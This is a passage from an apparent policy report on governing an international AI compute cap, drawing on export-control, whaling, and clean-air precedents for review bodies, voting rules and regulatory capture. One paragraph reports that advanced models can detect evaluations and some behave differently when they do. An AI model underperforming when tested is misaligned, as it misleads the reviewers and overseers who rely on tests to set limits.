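Between July 1999 and January 2002 the civilian limit rose about fifteenfold, or roughly threefold a year, the same rate at which the cap falls in the running example. Computer makers complained that ordinary business machines would soon need licences, and that the 180-day waiting period was long for their industry. Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. Clinton tripled the limit in January 2001, ten days before he left office, and George W. Bush more than doubled it a year later.

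### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, repeatedly examined the reasons given for these increases and found them weak. Its 1998 report reviewed the 1996 decision to loosen the controls. The administration had relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers up to a certain level were already too widespread to control. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis in the study to support that conclusion. The study also didn't address what countries of concern could do with such computers for military purposes, although its sponsors had asked for this.

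The legal duty to report to Congress did not ensure that increases were well justified. In 2001 the GAO called the justification for that January's increase inadequate, and in 2002 it found the case for raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS incomplete. The administration had not addressed the possibility that foreign governments would now freely buy computers they had struggled to build themselves, or how well the United States could monitor the use of computers after export.

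In December 2000 the auditors called the whole system ineffective because it rated each computer separately. A buyer could link many small, uncontrolled machines into a cluster that was faster than any machine the rules would have stopped. So officials may have been right that the limits had become unenforceable, even though they had not shown it.

Once a falling compute cap was low enough for a small cluster to reach within days, developers and officials could make the same argument, that the cap was unenforceable and should be raised. They might be right, but a review body would need better evidence than the Stanford study to judge whether they were. A treaty could require findings like those Congress asked for, but it would also need to give somebody the power to reject a report that omitted them. The GAO could only criticise, and the threshold increases took effect anyway.

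In 2006 the Commerce Department changed the measure itself. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counts 64-bit floating-point operations per second and weights them by the type of processor:

Adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × peak speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a machine built from non-vector processors reached at a peak speed of 2.5 trillion operations per second. Because the number and the unit changed together, outsiders could not easily tell how much looser the rule had become. A review body that started counting post-training compute as well as pre-training compute would create the same difficulty unless it published the cap on both measures for a time. The government kept raising the new limit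 in the 2010s as hardware improved.

### Speed and durability compared

| Rule | Who proposes a change | Who can block it | Minimum time | Direction allowed | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission | Parliament or Council | Three months, unless both waive it | Either | Unchanged as of 27 July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Secretary | Nobody outside the executive | None set | Either | Never revised; revoked in January 2025 |
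| AI Diffusion rule, model weights | Automatic exemption, tied to the best open model | Nobody outside the executive | None | Exemption could only loosen | Department announced rescission before compliance date |
| California, SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends | Legislature or governor | About a year without an urgency vote | Either | First recommendation due by 1 January 2027 |
| Computer export limits, 1998–2002 | President | Congress, by passing a law | 180 days, later 60 | Upward in practice | Five increases from 1999 to 2002 |

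All the completed changes in the table are increases. In the export case, the companies that wanted them had products waiting to ship, and the president needed nobody's consent. Most of the pressure on the EU threshold also came from governments that wanted it higher. So there is no example under existing compute rules of officials repeatedly tightening a limit against the wishes of the industry it covers. Expert review of a cap would require them to do that every year. The EU's emissions cap is the better precedent for tightening, and its yearly cuts were automatic.

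Kydland and Prescott proposed a two-year delay before new rules take effect, which assumes that the delay itself is hard to change. Congress, however, cut its own waiting period by two-thirds after less than three years, once the limit began to interfere with sales. A treaty delay on raising the cap would be harder to shorten only if the same clause protected both the delay and the cap.

How long a threshold lasts depends mostly on the kind of legal act that contains it. A president set the American threshold by executive order, so a later president could revoke it alone. The EU's threshold is in a statute, which Parliament and the Council have to amend together. The Commission can also update the threshold, but either Parliament or the Council can revoke that power on its own. These differences would also affect a compute treaty, since each member state would have to put the cap into domestic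 law. If one state did so by statute and another by executive order, the second could in effect leave the treaty as soon as a new president took office, long before it formally withdrew.

Domestic law also affects whether later cuts take legal effect. A state could avoid a new vote each time by passing a statute that applies whatever cap the treaty body has most recently set. American courts might resist this. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions made by the parties to the Montreal Protocol after ratification were not binding law in the United States, partly because treating them as binding would have raised constitutional doubts about delegating legislative power to an international body. A fixed decline schedule would largely avoid this problem, because the Senate or Congress would approve all future caps along with the treaty. Under expert review, the United States might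 need new domestic action for each cap.

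## Who would sit on the review body and how it would vote

A review body has three jobs: estimating how much algorithmic efficiency has grown, recommending a cap based on that estimate, and making the cap binding on governments. Most draft treaties do not separate these jobs.

### Estimating, recommending and deciding

Efficiency can be estimated by experiment, and two competent teams that test the same models by the same method should get roughly the same answer, whichever government pays them. Recommending a cap also requires a judgment about risk, because no experiment can show, for instance, whether the safety margin should be 2 or 4. Governments should make this decision because they have to stop the prohibited runs and deal with the companies that lose by it.

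| Job | Judgement needed | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate efficiency | Experiments and statistics | Permanent technical staff, with national institutes repeating the tests |
| Recommend a cap | Risk, enforceability, notice to developers | A small panel with fixed terms, working to a target in the treaty |
| Decide | Political | A council of governments |

If governments control the efficiency estimate as well as the decision, a government that objects to the cost of a cut can dispute the estimate instead. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls governments' line-by-line approval of the summaries for policymakers the sharpest independence problem at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A council that could edit an efficiency estimate in the same way would probably settle the number by bargaining. If the technical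 staff published the estimate before the council met, a government could still refuse the cut, but it would have to defend the refusal as a political choice.

The separation can't be complete, because choosing between a catch-up rate and a frontier rate means partly deciding how strict the cap should be. Negotiators would have to make that choice when they write the treaty.

### The institutions in the draft treaties

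Scher and colleagues would let their Executive Council admit members besides the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites and appoints the technical body's Director-General, all by consensus. Countries outside the council may join some of its debates and see sensitive information, but cannot vote.

The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall them at any time. The consensus rule appears to cover reappointment and recall too. If so, neither country could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term. That would give the Director-General a reason to avoid offending either country as the fourth year approaches. A single longer term would remove that pressure. The draft also needs a rule for who runs the technical body if the two countries cannot agree on a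 candidate.

Member states can force such an official out. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the post. Under Scher and colleagues' consensus rule, China could have blocked the dismissal. But either country could still close the technical body by refusing to vote for its budget, because the council's members fund it and have to agree on the amount. A clause that continued last year's budget until they agreed on a new one would prevent this.

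The technical body has seven divisions, including one for technical reviews, which would presumably estimate efficiency. The draft is unclear about whether a cap that the body proposes takes effect if the council doesn't act on it. The article on revisions lets the body change thresholds subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless somebody objects, but emergency changes lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The default matters because a government could block a cut by leaving it off the agenda if the council had to approve it, but would have to object openly if the cut took effect automatically.

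Individual training runs have a stricter default, since no run above 10^22 FLOP may start until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it. A cautious government that failed to get the cap lowered could therefore refuse runs close to the cap. Its rival could retaliate by refusing runs too, and developers could then no longer tell from the published cap which runs would be allowed.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same articles but a very different council. The council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected to two-year terms. Members have 24 hours to reach consensus on a new threshold. If they fail, a majority of those voting decides. Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires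 a two-thirds majority. All parties pay, on a scale based on UN contributions.

Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower or raise the cap even if the United States and China both voted against the change. Deadlock would therefore be rare, but the rule depends on the two countries with most of the world's AI hardware obeying a limit they had both opposed.

Under Miotti's treaty, an agency would eventually take over setting the threshold from the yearly conference. The same agency would also enforce the treaty and research powerful AI. It could lift the prohibition based on its own research, so outside scientists should at least check the evidence.

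*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and determine whether models above it posed an unacceptable risk. Governments would have to pause any project the institutes found too risky. The threshold triggers audits instead of a ban, but a cap could use the same network of institutes. The proposal has no voting rule for choosing between the institutes' results when they differ. In the running example, an institute that measured a fourfold gain would arrive at a cap of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while one that measured a ninefold gain would arrive at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

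| Draft | Who estimates and recommends | Who decides | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | United States and China, by consensus | Old cap stays |
| If Anyone Builds It | Technical secretariat | Majority of a 15-seat council | Old cap stays |
| Miotti | Nobody named at first, later an agency | Conference, later the agency | No rule |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Safety institutes | Safety institutes | No rule |

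### Finding the staff

The estimating team would need people who have trained large models, specialists in post-training, test designers, statisticians, and engineers who can work out a run's compute from chip records. Universities and research groups can supply much of this expertise. Epoch AI, for example, is outside the big laboratories and has produced several of the efficiency estimates described earlier. But reviewers also need somebody who has recently worked with the best methods to judge whether a company has handed over its own, and most people with that experience work for the companies.

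Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications about their models, and estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They think the group critical to frontier development is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. A review body of thirty would need only about 0.6 per cent of the 5,000 technical staff, but at least a fifth of Luan's group if its members had to be of that calibre.

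Almost all of the experts qualified to serve on the review body have worked for an AI laboratory, and many own shares in one. Banning anyone with past ties would exclude the experience the body needs, so it would have to settle for narrower rules, such as requiring staff to sell their shares and keeping them off tests of a former employer's models.

Pay is another obstacle. In 2025 the maximum salary on the main US federal pay scale was about $195,000, while technology companies were offering the most sought-after researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars. The treaty would change this market, because a cap and a research ban would put many of these researchers out of work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for helping them. The review body could employ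 some of them too, but it would have to hire part of its staff before the cap took effect, while salaries were still high, to prepare the reference models and tests.

Money does less to solve the problem of security clearance. Governments issue clearances mainly to their own citizens, and no international equivalent would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a recommendation that public auditors with clearance handle the most sensitive tests. It adds that an institute may get such access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. China would then have to rely on American estimates of how efficient American methods are.

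Mixed teams would be more credible. For inspections of suspected sites, Scher and colleagues require both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection to approve the team. If the same rule applied to reviewers, a government could exclude the person most likely to spot a hidden method. The treaty could limit how many reviewers each government can refuse.

The draft's secrecy rules also conflict with the need to repeat experiments. Staff may examine a developer's training data under supervision, with protection against copying, but they cannot test a training method without running it. They would have to run the tests on monitored clusters, perhaps the developer's own. A small group could handle the code and give the statisticians only compute totals and test scores. This would reduce leaks but leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

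Anyone who left the review body's small group of specialists would know the most efficient methods of several competing laboratories, so long careers there would be safer than short ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits most of its staff to seven years' service. If the review body did the same, about one in seven of its specialists would be looking for a new job each year.

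National quotas would make recruitment even harder. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Experience of large training runs is probably similarly concentrated. Quotas make more sense for the panel that recommends a cap than for the laboratory staff, because the panel's members weigh risks that every country would bear.

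### The UN panel and the national institutes

The United Nations already has a scientific body for AI with members from every region. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two members each from the United States and Germany.

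The UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour (Desmarais, 2026). UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records an objection that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. A compute treaty that gave this panel a formal role would therefore start with a body that the United States, one of the treaty's two essential parties, had voted against.

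The panel's mandate also differs greatly from a review body's. It produces an annual assessment of existing research. It does not recommend limits, and nothing in its mandate gives it access to companies' secret methods. Guterres told its first meeting that its work was scientific, in contrast to the policy work of an earlier advisory body (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Its first report, published on 1 July, covers seven fields from security to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A fuller report is due in 2027.

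Tucker and colleagues criticise that report for relying heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about AI capabilities, despite its own warning about developers who assess their own systems. They also note that it names its donors but not how much they gave, and includes no declarations of members' interests. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that in September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

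They also criticize the report for presenting a broad consensus and saying only that no member endorses every point. This criticism matters more for a cap, because a council choosing a safety margin needs to see the disagreement. If experts' estimates of an efficiency gain ranged from 4 to 20 and their report gave only 9, the council would not know that it needed at least a 2.2-fold margin to cover the highest estimate. The panel could still supply outside referees and candidates for the body that recommends the cap.

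The national institutes can run experiments, which the panel cannot. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But the institutes are parts of governments, which can change their purpose. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China had no official national institute in early 2025, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which lists five Chinese organisations with similar functions. Two of these, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also train their own models.

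Several institutes could run the same tests independently, and the median result would count under the treaty. If two of five institutes reported false figures, the median would still lie within the range of the three honest results. This method needs enough institutes with expertise, but the UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, cannot assess the most capable models.

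### Voting rules

Consensus requires every member's agreement, and a supermajority requires a fixed share above half, such as two-thirds. A double majority requires separate majorities in two groups, such as developed and developing countries under the Montreal Protocol. Under negative consensus, a proposal passes unless every member rejects it.

Suppose each council member has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a justified cut, independently of the others.

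| Rule | Council | Chance that the cut passes |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | United States and China | 64% |
| Consensus | 15 members | 4% |
| Three-quarters | 15 members | 65% |
| Two-thirds | 15 members | 94% |
| Two-thirds, including the United States and China | 15 members | 62% |
| Simple majority | 15 members | more than 99% |
| Negative consensus | United States and China | 96% |

Allies vote together, so real votes are not independent, but the ranking is still informative. Scher and colleagues' draft would give each new council member a veto, so a larger council would find it harder to lower the cap. If the council had only two members, any supermajority would require both to agree.

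A supermajority of countries could pass a cut over the objections of the states that have to carry it out. If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States, with the 75 per cent share given above, could pass any proposal alone under a two-thirds rule, and China, with 15 per cent, could block one only if the required share were above 85 per cent. Requiring a two-thirds majority of the council that includes both leading states avoids both problems. In the table, this rule does almost as well as consensus between those two states alone, and it gives other countries a say.

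Under negative consensus, a decision stands unless every member agrees to reject it. The rule comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has used it for rulings in trade disputes since 1995. Before then, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Now every member, including the winner, would have to agree to reject it. If a compute treaty used this rule, the technical body's proposed cap would take effect as long as either the United States or China supported it. This would give unelected staff a great deal of power, and a government that expected to oppose most cuts would have little reason to sign.

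The WTO's experience also shows that deadlock can shift from rulings to appointments. Appointing its appeal judges still required ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019. A losing government can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling without effect. Negative consensus on the cap would be vulnerable in a similar way if a single government could keep the Director-General's post empty.

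### Why deadlock favours one side

Suppose country A would accept new models with up to 9 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, measured from the base year, while country B wants to hold the limit at 10^24. Both countries must agree to any change. Efficiency triples every year, and after two years the technical body proposes a compromise.

| Outcome after two years | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute allowed | Who gets what they want |
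|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, constant default | 1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | A |
| No agreement, default falls threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^24 | B |
| Compromise | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 | Neither fully |

If the old cap stays in force by default, A rejects the compromise and gets its preferred limit, whereas B does so if the cap falls by default. Only the default differs between the two cases, since the countries' wishes, the evidence and the voting rule are the same. Negotiators who leave the default unstated therefore favor, in practice, whoever wants more training.

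A loose default can eventually become too loose even for A. After three years, the constant cap would allow three times what A wants. If each country judges a limit by how many times higher or lower it is than the country's ideal, A would at that point find the compromise level of 3 × 10^24 no worse than the deadlock and might accept it. By then, developers could have trained models with 27 times the effective compute that B was trying to prevent.

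A falling default can also lower the cap too far. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, after two years the cap would be a quarter of what even B wanted. Both countries would then gain from raising it. The delay would have held back their research, but it would not have resulted in dangerous models.

Scher and colleagues chose the constant default, which would be neutral only if their research ban stopped efficiency from growing.

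### The International Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission has operated under both kinds of default. Under its 1946 convention, members can change catch limits by three-quarters of the votes cast, based on scientific findings. The findings come from a scientific committee of mostly government nominees and some invited experts. A government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change.

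In its first decades, the commission's default was a generous catch limit. It measured the Antarctic catch in blue whale units, each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The limit began at 16,000 units and stayed close to 15,000 for most of the 1950s. Whale numbers were falling, so the same limit let whalers take a growing share of the remaining whales, much as a constant compute cap allows more capability every year. Many scientists urged deeper cuts, but governments with whaling fleets could object or leave, as Norway and the Netherlands did in 1959. After bringing in outside population experts, the commission cut the limit to 10,000 units for the 1963–64 season and to 4,500 two seasons later.

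In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero, one vote more than the three-quarters majority it needed. Its membership had more than doubled since the early 1970s, largely because countries without whaling industries had joined. The three-quarters rule had made it difficult to cut catch limits, and now it made the ban difficult to lift. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the moratorium stayed in force. In 2018 they rejected Japan's proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the following year.

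The commission also had a formula for setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It replaced a formula adopted in 1974, which had failed partly because scientists could not agree on the biological quantities it required. The new procedure uses only past catches and surveys of whale numbers. Scientists tested it in hundred-year simulations of whale populations, including some in which the data were wrong. If governments stop surveying, the procedure gradually reduces the catch limit.

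The scientific committee recommended the formula unanimously. Its chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the commission had not adopted it. The commission accepted it in 1994 but would not apply it until members agreed on an inspection system, and those talks collapsed in 2006. Norway, which had objected to the ban, has used a version of the formula to set its own quotas.

Better science could not end this dispute, because many governments opposed commercial whaling at any level. A compute formula would fail in the same way if some parties wanted to hold capability constant and others wanted to end AI development, so negotiators have to agree on the target first. Scientists could still copy the testing done for whaling by running a proposed cap formula against simulated efficiency jumps, late data and false reports from laboratories before anyone signed.

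The right of objection is a poor model for a cap. Norway catches several hundred minke whales a year without defeating the purpose of the ban, but a single country exempt from a lower compute cap could train the model the cap was meant to prevent. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues includes no such right. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. They concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce, and give the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. If the cap fell by default, a country that wanted more training would lose every deadlock, as Japan did, and would have a growing reason to leave.

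## How a review could be captured or manipulated

Good voting rules cannot protect a cap if someone with an interest in the result controls the evidence or picks the people who judge it. Economists call steady influence of this kind regulatory capture. George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They give votes and campaign money in return, and one of the main things they get is protection from new competitors.

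Stigler ran one of his tests on a numerical limit, the maximum truck weights that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States with better roads tended to allow heavier trucks, but so did states where farmers owned many trucks and states where railways carried freight over long distances. Trucks were less of a threat to railways on long hauls.

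Stigler's theory implies that capture can make a cap stricter as well as looser. A company that already owns a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would gain from a very low cap on new training, because newcomers could not catch up. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the company could keep that model.

Later writers narrowed the idea of regulatory capture. Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1976 that politicians also need consumers' votes, so an industry seldom gets everything it wants. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, the agency knows more about a company than legislators do, and the company rewards it for keeping quiet. James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they share its background and want its respect. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof, under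 which a critic should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended and worked to bring about that shift.

That standard helps separate capture from honest error. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, the chance that eight yearly reviews in a row would all set the cap too high is 1 in 256. Such a run would justify an investigation but would not prove capture, since a flawed method can also err in one direction. For example, small experiments can understate gains that grow with scale.

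Governments may also openly decide to loosen the cap, which is legitimate political control. In the running example, they could vote after two years to double the intended effective compute, which at a ninefold efficiency gain would give a cap of 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. They would get the same cap by pressing the technical staff to report a gain of 4.5 instead of 9, but that would be capture, because it presents a political decision as a technical measurement.

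### Company data and the timing of disclosure

| Channel | Who gains | Effect on the cap | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held by companies | Developers that want larger runs | Looser | Compute reports that do not match chip logs or electricity use |
| Timing of disclosure | Developers with a better method | Looser if they wait, stricter if they reveal results early | Results that cluster around data dates |
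| Benchmarks | Developers that know the questions | Looser if models underperform | Lower scores for reviewers than for customers |
| Movement of staff | Past and future employers | Usually looser | Decisions that favour one company, followed by a job there |
| Funding | The funder | Either | Undeclared contracts, unpublished results |
| Pressure from states | Governments with companies near the cap, or with better algorithms than their rivals | Either | Unexplained dismissals, budget cuts, edited estimates |

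Reviewers depend on companies even for general knowledge of the field. *Training Compute Thresholds* says that much of its guidance comes from limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

A company that wants a looser cap has a reason to exaggerate the compute it used. Suppose that after two years a developer matches the stored reference models with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a twentyfold gain, but reports 10^23. Reviewers who believed the report would find a tenfold gain and set the cap at 10^23 FLOP, twice as high as it should be. Existing proposals mostly aim to detect underreporting, because a company escapes the EU's duties by reporting too little. The Joint Research Centre study would compare two calculations of a run's compute and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, so a twofold exaggeration would not be flagged.

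The study also recommends investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The developer could have secretly exceeded the limit or found a much better method, and reviewers would have to establish which before using the result to set the cap. If they mistook a concealed violation for an efficiency gain, they would lower the cap for every honest developer.

*Training Compute Thresholds* warns that companies could time their projects around review dates, and could also try to influence when a threshold changes by disclosing capabilities that they never deploy.

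A company can keep the cap too high for an extra year by waiting a few weeks to reveal a more efficient method. In the review timetable used earlier, a method that the company reveals just before the two-year data date affects the cap six months later, at two and a half years. If the company waits until just after the data date, the method first affects the cap at three and a half years. If the method is three times more efficient, the cap is three times too high during that extra year.

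A company can hurt a rival by disclosing an efficiency gain to the reviewers early. Suppose its secret training method is four times as efficient as its competitor's, and it proves this to the reviewers without publishing the method. If the reviewers then cut the cap to a quarter of its current level, the company can still train models as good as before, while its competitor loses three-quarters of its effective compute.

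Companies already choose which results outsiders see. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Meta wanted a high rank, and picking the best of many results exaggerates progress. In a cap review, the same company might submit its worst result to understate progress.

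### Benchmarks and test conditions

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, far above any earlier model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI said in January that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

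The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the earlier version was a different model and OpenAI may have allowed it more computing time. But outsiders could not rule out cheating from the published record, and a review body would need to be able to do so. Epoch AI also compiles the public compute figures behind several of the efficiency estimates described earlier, so its contracts with developers would matter to any review body that relied on those figures.

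A developer that sees the test questions in advance could distort the review in either direction. If it wants publicity, it can train on the questions to raise its score, which makes algorithms look more efficient than they are and would lead reviewers to cut the cap too far. If it wants a looser cap, it can train its model to fail the questions, though this is harder to keep up in public because customers want capable models.

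A model may also distort a test without instruction from its developer. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that advanced models can often detect a test, and that some behave differently when they do. If a model performs worse in tests than in ordinary use, reviewers will underestimate efficiency and set the cap too high.

### Staff and money

Officials who hope to work for a company may treat it leniently. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The results may differ because the future employers valued different things. An AI company might hire a reviewer for technical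 ability, for knowledge of rivals' methods or as thanks for a lenient estimate, and only some of these motives would give the reviewer a reason to loosen the cap.

People already move between AI companies and the government bodies that evaluate AI. Paul Christiano, who led the safety work at the American AI Safety Institute, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of bias, but a reviewer who expects to return to the industry may avoid making enemies there.

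Research on passive smoking shows how closely conclusions can correlate with funding. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles in 1998. Of the 39 that found passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with links to the tobacco industry. The articles summarised much the same evidence, so the choice of authors mattered a great deal. The industry may, however, have chosen scientists who already agreed with it. A review body could face the same problem if companies paid for its tests or supplied free computing time.

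### Pressure from governments

A government can falsify the evidence that a review relies on. From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, Soviet whaling fleets killed nearly 180,000 more whales than they reported to the International Whaling Commission. In the Southern Hemisphere, they killed more than 48,000 humpbacks and reported about 2,700. Scientists who relied on the reports could not explain why some populations were collapsing. The large-scale cheating mostly ended after members placed foreign observers on whaling ships in 1972, but the true figures were not public until Russian scientists revealed them in 1993. The commission's later formula for catch limits uses past catches, so false reports would have directly affected the calculation.

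Local officials may resist too. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions or interfered with monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Any city or state with a large AI company would have a similar reason to warn the company of an inspection.

Governments and companies could use exemptions to loosen the rules without changing the cap. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may allow runs above the cap for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe, although the council's members can veto this. A developer could describe a general model as a medical one to get an exemption. The technical body also decides which training techniques to put on the approved list, so a company could lobby for its own technique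 and against a competitor's. Reviewers would miss both kinds of manipulation if they checked only the level of the cap.

### How companies could capture a schedule

A fixed schedule has no yearly estimate to manipulate, so anyone who wants to influence it has to do so while negotiators are writing it. Lobbyists could do this without lying, because published estimates of yearly efficiency growth start at 1.57 times, and a company could cite a respectable study for that figure. If efficiency actually tripled each year, a schedule that divided the cap by 1.57 each year would allow seven times the intended effective compute after three years.

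Lobbying over the starting cap has a different effect from lobbying over the divisor. Raising the starting cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP triples the effective compute allowed in every year. Lowering the divisor from 3 to 2.5 does less at first, but if efficiency triples each year, it increases the allowance about 2.5-fold after five years and sixfold after ten. Companies that plan far ahead should therefore care most about the divisor. By comparison, a captured review body that always reported half the true efficiency gain since the base year would only double the cap.

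When the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990 to reduce acid rain, it included many special allocations for particular states and companies, as Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee described in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998). The law also limited the total and scaled down other allocations to fit, so companies had a reason to oppose favours to others. But a compute cap applies to each training run separately, so an exemption for one developer takes nothing directly from the others, who may ask for their own instead of opposing it.

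A fixed schedule is harder to capture quietly than an expert review because it is written once, in a negotiation that journalists and rival governments follow closely, whereas few outsiders would follow a review's yearly dispute over test settings. But whoever wins a favourable schedule keeps it, and companies can seek amendments later, as the EU's emissions cap and America's export limits on computers showed.

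### The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee

American governments have fought for a decade over the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, an expert body with a job much like a cap reviewer's. Its seven members advise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on limits for common air pollutants, which the law requires to be reviewed every five years. The head of the agency sets the limits but must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. Whoever appoints the members can dismiss them at will, as Judge Tatel explained in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Andrew Wheeler* (2020).

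In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from all of the agency's advisory committees, saying this would strengthen the committees' independence. The rule did not bar people paid by regulated companies. The agency had long let grant-holders serve if they stayed out of matters concerning their own grants, and federal ethics rules let even a drug company's chemist advise on trial standards for the whole industry. According to the scientists who sued, the agency emailed members to ask whether they held grants and then removed those who said yes.

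The courts took two and a half years to end the ban. District judges dismissed the first three cases, two of them because the judges thought the law left the matter to the agency, according to the Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020). Two appeals courts ruled for the scientists in March and April 2020, and Judge Cote (2020) struck down the ban in New York. The Hill's *Court says EPA erred in blocking agency grantees from serving* reported that she wrote that the EPA had given no reason for abandoning its earlier practice. The agency did not appeal. But her ruling did not require it to reopen any committee's membership, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*.

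By then the committee was reviewing the annual limit for fine particles, or soot, which was 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Its members could not agree on whether to lower the limit, and the EPA kept it in December 2020. In 2021 the next administration dismissed all the members and reappointed two, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. The new committee unanimously favoured a lower limit. Most members recommended 8 to 10 micrograms, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. The agency chose 9 in 2024.

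Membership does not explain the whole change, because the EPA had updated its scientific assessment in between, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). A better comparison is with a panel of specialists that helped the committee with fine particles until the EPA disbanded it in 2018. Its former members met on their own the following year, examined the evidence then available and recommended 8 to 10 micrograms. The two groups gave different advice on roughly the same evidence, which is a reason to worry about who appoints the experts, though it does not show which group was right.

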